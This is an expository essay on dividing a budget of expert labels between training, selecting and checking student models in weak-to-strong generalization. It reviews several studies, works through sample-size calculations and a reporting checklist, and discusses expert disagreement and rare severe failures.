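Another option is to show the judge a short and a long version of the same content. Their quality is the same, so any consistent preference must come from the length. This measures the judge's length bias without expert labels, but only when the chooser can rewrite the replies without changing their content.

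Trusted labels can also train a small program to read the judge's preference from its internal state instead of its verdict. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) did this with 256 human labels. The method beat corrections based on the verdict when superficial features misled the judge, but gained almost nothing otherwise.

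## Dividing an expert-label budget between training, selection and checking

The calculations so far have used every trusted label either to choose a student or to check it. But trusted labels can also train a student, and some experiments suggest that training is the better use.

### Training on the labels instead of choosing with them

Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, made this argument about weakly supervised learning, an older field in which models learn from cheap labels, often produced by hand-written rules. Researchers in that field tuned their methods on validation sets of true labels, sometimes thousands of them, while presenting the methods as needing only weak labels. Zhu and colleagues tested training on those true labels instead.

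They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, on eight English datasets: four for classifying texts, two for identifying how things mentioned in a sentence are related, and two for finding names. They compared plain fine-tuning on the weak labels with four more elaborate methods. When they used true labels to choose the settings and the stopping point, all five methods beat the weak labels they had learned from. When they used weak labels instead, the methods barely beat those labels and did no better than with settings picked at random. The gains from choosing with true labels usually leveled off at about 30 labels per class.

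The same labels were usually more useful for training than for tuning. With fewer than five per class, the better use was tuning COSINE, one of the best of the elaborate methods. With ten per class, which is 20 labels on a yes-or-no task, a model trained only on the true labels beat COSINE on three of the four text datasets. Direct training often needed 10 to 20 labels per class to beat COSINE on the relation datasets, and it needed 50 and 400 labeled sentences on the two name-finding datasets. The directly trained models used fixed settings and a fixed number of training steps, so they needed no extra labels for tuning.

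Zhu and colleagues also tested a simple two-stage baseline. They fine-tuned the model on the weak labels, using the true labels to choose the settings, and then continued training it on those same true labels. Even with five true labels per class, this baseline matched or beat the more elaborate methods in nearly every case, including when those methods got the same second stage. With 50 per class, training on the weak labels first added less than 1% to what the true labels achieved alone on six of the eight datasets.

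The second stage worked best when about half of the true labels contradicted the weak ones, and accuracy fell substantially when more than 70% agreed. If a weak supervisor is 90% accurate, only about 10 of 100 randomly drawn trusted labels will contradict it. Training labels could therefore be collected on examples where the supervisor is probably wrong, but they would be a biased sample for choosing a configuration or checking it.

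These results may not carry over fully to weak-to-strong training. The weak labels often came from simple rules, and a fine-tuned model makes different mistakes. The tasks were also easy enough for a small model to learn from a few dozen examples.

### What a fixed budget should buy

Mallen and Belrose (2024) asked the same question about weak-to-strong training in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. In most of their experiments, the weak supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student had eight billion. They trained the student first on weak labels and then on true ones, using held-out labels to decide when to stop each stage. They counted those held-out labels toward the budget, which most earlier work did not do.

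They priced a true label at $1 and a weak label at 10 cents. The dollars are fictitious, and they note that a real label in the situations they have in mind would cost orders of magnitude more, so it is easier to think of the budget as a number of true labels. Averaged over five yes-or-no tasks, the best way to spend it fell into three regimes:

- With a budget of 64 or less, it was best to buy only weak labels. There weren't enough labels of either kind to finish training, and the weak ones went further.
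- From 256 to 512, a mixture was best. The weak labels taught the student most of what they could, and the true ones then improved it.
- From 1,024 upward, it was best to buy only true labels.

The table gives this method's best accuracy on three of the tasks. The figures in the last column are for a fully spent budget, and are approximate because the published shares are rounded.

| Budget, in true labels | Best accuracy | Weak share of labels | What the budget buys |
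|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% | 170 weak |
| 65 | 70% | 100% | 650 weak |
| 257 | 77% | 90% | 1,200 weak, 135 true |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% | 420 weak, 980 true |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% | 4,097 true |

On these three tasks, some weak labels were still worth buying at 1,025. A better supervisor made the mixed regime less pronounced, because weak labels alone then worked better. The budget excludes the 8,000 true labels that trained the supervisor.

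Adding two worked examples to each prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 points at the same cost. Using the true labels for the examples the student was least sure about gave 79% accuracy instead of 77% at a budget of 257, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. The confidence term, which had helped a lot in the largest OpenAI experiments, had little effect.

Mallen and Belrose then tried larger students on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Even 1,024 true labels did not reliably bring out what an eight-billion-parameter model knew, while 256 brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. The comparison isn't clean, since OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o-mini in ways that might make MMLU easy for it.

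Both studies used small or outdated models, so their exact thresholds may not hold for current ones. But if stronger students do need fewer examples to bring out what they know, training will use less of the label budget as models improve. Checking will still need as many labels, because it takes just as many to score a larger student with the same precision.

### Learning when to trust the supervisor

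More recent methods use true labels to decide which weak labels the student should learn from. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train the student to estimate whether it can answer a question correctly. They train it on its own answers to questions from ARC, a science dataset, marked right or wrong using the true answers. On the target task, the student learns from its own answer when it estimates at least an 80% chance of answering correctly. Otherwise, it learns from the weak label, after the method averages that label with those of similar questions.

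With a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter student, this beat plain training by about 2.5 points on each of three tasks. Part of the gain on two of them came from the averaging step, which needs no true labels. Averaging alone gained 1.8 points on science questions and 1.4 on reading comprehension, but nothing on commonsense reasoning.

The student's estimates also became less reliable on tasks unlike ARC. Lang and colleagues measured how often a question the student could answer received a higher estimate than one it couldn't, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. The figure was 89% on the science questions, 64% on a harder reasoning task and 48% on school mathematics. Mathematics would therefore require true labels closer to the target task.

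The activation-based filter described earlier uses far more true labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on about 100,000 labels for general knowledge, about 7,500 for mathematics and 50,000 for chess. On chess, a filter trained on only 100 labels scored a correct weak label above an incorrect one 76% of the time, rising to 84% with 1,000 labels, 89% with 10,000 and 96% with 50,000. A few hundred labels can therefore produce a rough filter, but the published gains come from much larger sets. The labeled questions also need the same form as those in the target task. A filter trained on chess was right only 56% of the time on multiple-choice questions.

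Choosing how strict the filter should be also takes labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used 3,000 labels to find the loosest threshold that would keep errors among the retained chess labels below 10%. Their threshold kept 16% of the examples and met the target on new data. However, after correcting for having compared 3,000 thresholds, the lowest error rate they could guarantee was 15%. They suggest comparing only about 100 thresholds, but Hoeffding's inequality, which they used for the guarantee, would still give no better than 12%. This inequality is loose when errors are rare, so a tighter bound might guarantee a lower error rate.

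| Method | True labels needed | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Training directly on true labels (Zhu and colleagues) | 10 to 20 per class on most tasks | the target task |
| Weak labels, then true labels (Mallen and Belrose) | about 135 from a budget of 257 | the target task |
| Student's own estimates (Lang and colleagues) | number not stated | another dataset |
| Filter on the supervisor's activations (Uzunoğlu and colleagues) | 7,500 to 100,000 | another dataset, or the same task for chess |

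The last two methods make sense when a related dataset already has plenty of true labels. With only a few hundred labels, all for the target task, the two-stage baseline is a more practical way to use them for training.

### A plan for 500 labels

Suppose someone has 500 trusted labels and 20 trained students. As in the earlier model, the students' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, and any two students have a discordance rate of 10%. The average student is 2.5 points more accurate than the weak supervisor, and a student chosen with 100 labels is therefore 5 points more accurate than the supervisor on average. Students probably resemble each other more than they resemble the supervisor, so let the discordance rate between the chosen student and the supervisor be 20%.

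Checking this lead can take more labels than choosing the student. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true lead of 5 points with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the chooser needs:

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.84)² × (0.2 − 0.05²)/0.05² ≈ 490

That would leave ten labels for choosing. The table compares more balanced splits, and its last column gives the chance that the check shows a significant lead, averaged over how good the chosen student might be.

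| Labels for choosing | Labels for checking | Average regret | Average true lead | Margin on the measured lead (95%) | Chance of confirming a lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 3.7 points | 2.5 points | ±3.9 | 39% |
| 50 | 450 | 1.7 | 4.5 | ±4.1 | 65% |
| 100 | 400 | 1.2 | 5.0 | ±4.4 | 69% |
| 200 | 300 | 0.8 | 5.4 | ±5.0 | 66% |
| 300 | 200 | 0.6 | 5.6 | ±6.1 | 56% |
| 400 | 100 | 0.5 | 5.8 | ±8.7 | 37% |
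| 500 | 0 | 0.4 | 5.8 | none | none |

Using 100 labels to choose and 400 to check gives the best chance of confirming a lead, but any split from 50/450 to 200/300 does almost as well. Choosing a student at random to save labels for the check lowers that chance, because a randomly chosen student has a smaller lead.

The right split also depends on whether the check could change which model is used. If the chosen student will go into use regardless of the result, the chooser may prefer to use 400 labels for selection and gain about 0.8 points of accuracy. If a disappointing result would mean keeping the supervisor, a precise check matters more.

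On yes-or-no questions, the chooser can do better by having experts label disagreements between the chosen student and the supervisor, as when comparing two students. About 100 of them give the same 80% chance as 490 random questions. This allows a different plan:

- 100 random labels to choose the student
- 100 labels on questions where the chosen student and the supervisor disagree
- 300 random labels to estimate the chosen student's accuracy, to within about 5 points if it is 75% accurate

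The 300 random questions will include about 60 more disagreements. With 160 in total, the chance of confirming a true 5-point lead is about 94%. The chooser has to pick the student before sending the disagreements to the experts, because a different student would disagree with the supervisor on different questions.

### Where training fits into the plan

Neither plan sets aside labels for training, but after using the 100 selection labels to choose a student, the chooser can train that student further on them. Zhu and colleagues' two-stage baseline reused its validation labels in this way. Scoring the retrained student on the checking set still gives an unbiased result.

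The extra training can make the student worse, as it did on two of the eight datasets with one of the elaborate methods. That method's first stage had already used the true labels to decide how much weight to give each weak label. With no labels left for selection, the chooser would learn that the student had got worse only from the final check.

A safer option is to move 150 labels from checking to training and keep all 100 selection labels. The chooser can then use the selection set to compare each promising student before and after the second stage. This leaves 250 labels for checking, which widens the margin of error on the measured lead from 4.4 to 5.5 points but doesn't change the average regret. The second stage is worth trying if it is likely to improve the student and the wider margin is acceptable.

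The list of candidates should also include a student trained only on the 150 true labels. If it scores as well as the others, the weak labels are adding little, and the simplest way to get a better student may be to buy more true labels.

### What expert labels cost

Published accounts rarely say how much expert time a label takes, but one recent project gives enough detail to work it out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals that an AI model had written in response to 45 prompts. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals, each labeled to show which proposal is better.

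Four researchers worked on each prompt. For every five prompts, they each spent 90 minutes scoring the proposals, then 60 minutes discussing their disagreements in pairs. The nine groups of five prompts took 4 × 9 × 2.5 = 90 hours of researcher time, or about an hour for each pair in the final benchmark.

At that rate, 500 labels would take about 490 hours, or 12 weeks of full-time work for one person. Baig and colleagues say only that they paid professional rates. If an expert costs $100 an hour, 500 labels would cost about $49,000, more than twice the $18,000 that the nine AI agents described earlier spent on designing training methods. For a task like this, expert labels could easily cost more than finding and training the student.

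These figures are for an unusually slow task. A doctor might sort a referral in two minutes, or 500 referrals in about 17 hours. It is best to time an expert on the first 20 examples before deciding how many labels to buy.

Reusing existing expert judgments is cheaper than collecting new ones. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and labeled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. That is twelve times as many examples as in TASTE. But the reviewers were judging finished papers rather than proposals, and some of those papers may have been in the student model's pretraining data.

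### What 92 labels can show

The best model on TASTE, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels on 60% of the pairs. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Even this range is too narrow, because the pairs come from only 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs.

Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models. If all 19 had been guessing independently, the highest score would have been nearly 60% on average. The real figure is probably lower, since the models are likely to make similar choices and each score averages several runs with different wording and order. There is other evidence that Fable 5 has some ability. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and by the same amount when it had to score proposals one at a time. But the 60% alone is weak evidence, and the differences among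 the other models are very weak evidence of which is better. Baig and colleagues give the same warning about comparing models.

If the 20 students in the plan above had to judge research proposals, 92 labels would still be useful for choosing a student, but they would be of little use for showing that the chosen student was better than its supervisor unless it was much better.

### When experts disagree

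Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed on 53% of comparisons, barely above chance. After the discussion, they agreed on 68% of the judgments they felt strongly confident about. Keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale raised agreement further, and Baig and colleagues estimate it at 77% for the final benchmark.

These figures show how many extra labels disagreement costs. If two experts make independent mistakes at the same rate e, they agree on a share a = 1 − 2e(1 − e) of yes-or-no questions. The factor 1 − 2e, by which such mistakes shrink a measured difference, is then √(2a − 1), so the number of labels needed grows by a factor of:

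1/(2a − 1)

| Agreement between experts | Implied error rate | Labels needed instead of 670 |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 38% | about 11,000 |
| 68% | 20% | 1,900 |
| 77% | 13% | 1,200 |
| 90% | 5% | 840 |

The figure for 53% agreement is very uncertain, because the formula's result grows without limit as agreement approaches 50%. But it shows that first impressions on a task like this are almost worthless for comparing students, however many are collected. An hour of discussion may help more than additional labels.

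The table doesn't show that filtering favors easy pairs. Only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion, among proposals for the same prompt, came from strongly confident judgments. In those pairs the better proposal is obvious to somebody, so they don't test whether a student is good at close calls. This same shift toward easy questions can reverse a comparison between two configurations.

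A single expert can also have a lot of influence. One researcher supplied about 40% of TASTE's labels because they reported strong confidence more often than the others. Limiting how often each proposal could appear had already reduced that share from 66%. A student could therefore do well partly by matching one person's preferences.

Some disagreements can be fixed. Baig and colleagues used transcripts of the discussions to sort the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. More time would probably help, as the researchers had about six minutes per proposal. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that neither they nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

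Other disagreements are harder to resolve. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work on new problems, and in 21% they weighted importance, novelty and practicality differently. A vote can produce a label in these cases, but the label only records the majority opinion. The chooser can sometimes wait for an experiment to settle a disagreement about facts. When the researchers disagree about values, someone has to decide before labeling starts whose preferences the student should follow.

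Disagreement also makes it tempting to use signals that are easier to collect than expert labels. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) allow such signals only for training and analysis, where they use weak labels based on how much attention an item attracted. The labels in their test of design judgment come only from panels of at least three experts, with at least 60% agreement as the main requirement. They also found that the order of the items gave away the answer in many pairs, because the better item was on the same side about 92% of the time. A student that always chose that side would have looked excellent. Shuffling the sides reduced the 92% to half.

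### When experts cannot check the answer

Agreement between experts doesn't help if they all miss the same thing. Mallen and Belrose give the example of deciding whether a complex AI-written program has a subtle security flaw. Two reviewers who both overlook the flaw will agree that the program is safe, and a student that finds it will be marked wrong.

In that situation the experts are another weak supervisor. If their mistakes are independent, the better student still tends to score higher. A student that is always right would match experts with a 13% error rate 87% of the time, while another expert with the same error rate would match them only 77% of the time. But if the weak labels contain similar mistakes, a student that copies those mistakes could again score higher than a better student.

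The best remedy is to use questions whose answers don't depend on an expert's opinion at the time, such as working programs with planted flaws or old cases whose outcomes are now known. These questions won't be a random sample of the student's future work, so results on them are a weaker measure of its overall accuracy. But a student that misses most of the planted flaws should not replace its supervisor, even if it agrees with the reviewers more often than the supervisor does.

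### Rare and severe failures

A student with a good average score can also have rare but dangerous failures. If a random sample of n cases contains no failures of a given kind, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 300 random labels in the plan above can therefore rule out a severe failure only if it occurs in more than about 1% of cases. If a student adds a security flaw to one program in 1,000, a random sample of 300 programs would contain no flawed ones 74% of the time. It would take about 3,000 labels to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

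A random sample is a poor way to find failures like these. If 1% of hospital referrals are urgent, a random sample of 300 will include about three urgent ones. The chooser could instead collect 50 referrals known to have been urgent. If a student handles all 50 correctly, its error rate on urgent cases is probably below 6%, which three cases would be too few to show.

The chooser should report the result for those 50 separately. Suppose an error on an urgent case does 100 times as much harm as any other error. Urgent cases then account for about half of the expected harm when the error rate is the same everywhere, but for only 1% of average accuracy. A student could gain a point of accuracy on routine referrals, become much worse on urgent ones and still have the higher average accuracy.

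It is better to use the 50 cases to check that the chosen student meets a minimum standard than to pick the best of the 20 students, because with so few cases the top score would depend a lot on luck. If the chosen student fails, the runner-up needs a check on new cases.

Targeted cases find only the kinds of failure someone anticipated. Where an unforeseen failure could do serious harm, the student also needs limits on what it can do without review, and experts need to keep checking a sample of its decisions after deployment.

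### What to disclose

Readers can judge a claim about a chosen student only if they know how many candidates were compared to choose it. Zhu and colleagues recommend that researchers state how they selected their models and how much the selection relied on true labels. They also recommend reporting how many true labels ordinary training would need to reach the same performance, and including the two-stage baseline whenever a method uses extra true labels.

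True labels used to train the weak supervisor, train a filter or set the filter's threshold are easy to overlook, but they count toward the budget. In their general-knowledge experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the true answers to count the correct weak labels, then made every method's training set that size, up to a limit of 2,000. They disclose this, and it was fair to all the methods they compared, but someone with a new task would need another way to choose the size.

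For the 500-label plan with yes-or-no questions, a full disclosure might look like this:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Trusted labels and their uses | 100 to choose, then 100 on disagreements and 300 at random to check |
| Other true labels | 8,000 to train the weak supervisor |
| Sampling and label quality | drawn at random from last year's cases; experts could not settle 12; two experts agreed on 90% of those rechecked |
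| Configurations tried | 20, with one training run each and only the last checkpoint scored |
| Rounds of scoring | one, after all 20 students were trained |
| Freshness of the check | nobody scored any student on the checking labels until the choice was final |
| Simple baseline | a student trained only on the 100 selection labels, scored on the checking set after the choice |
| Severe failures | none in 50 urgent cases, reported separately |

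The reported number of configurations should include failed runs, abandoned ideas and any checkpoints or random seeds that someone compared. If people or AI agents designed new configurations after seeing scores, the number of rounds matters as much as the number of students. If anyone changed the student after seeing the result of the check, the report should also give that first result and say whether the final figure comes from new labels.
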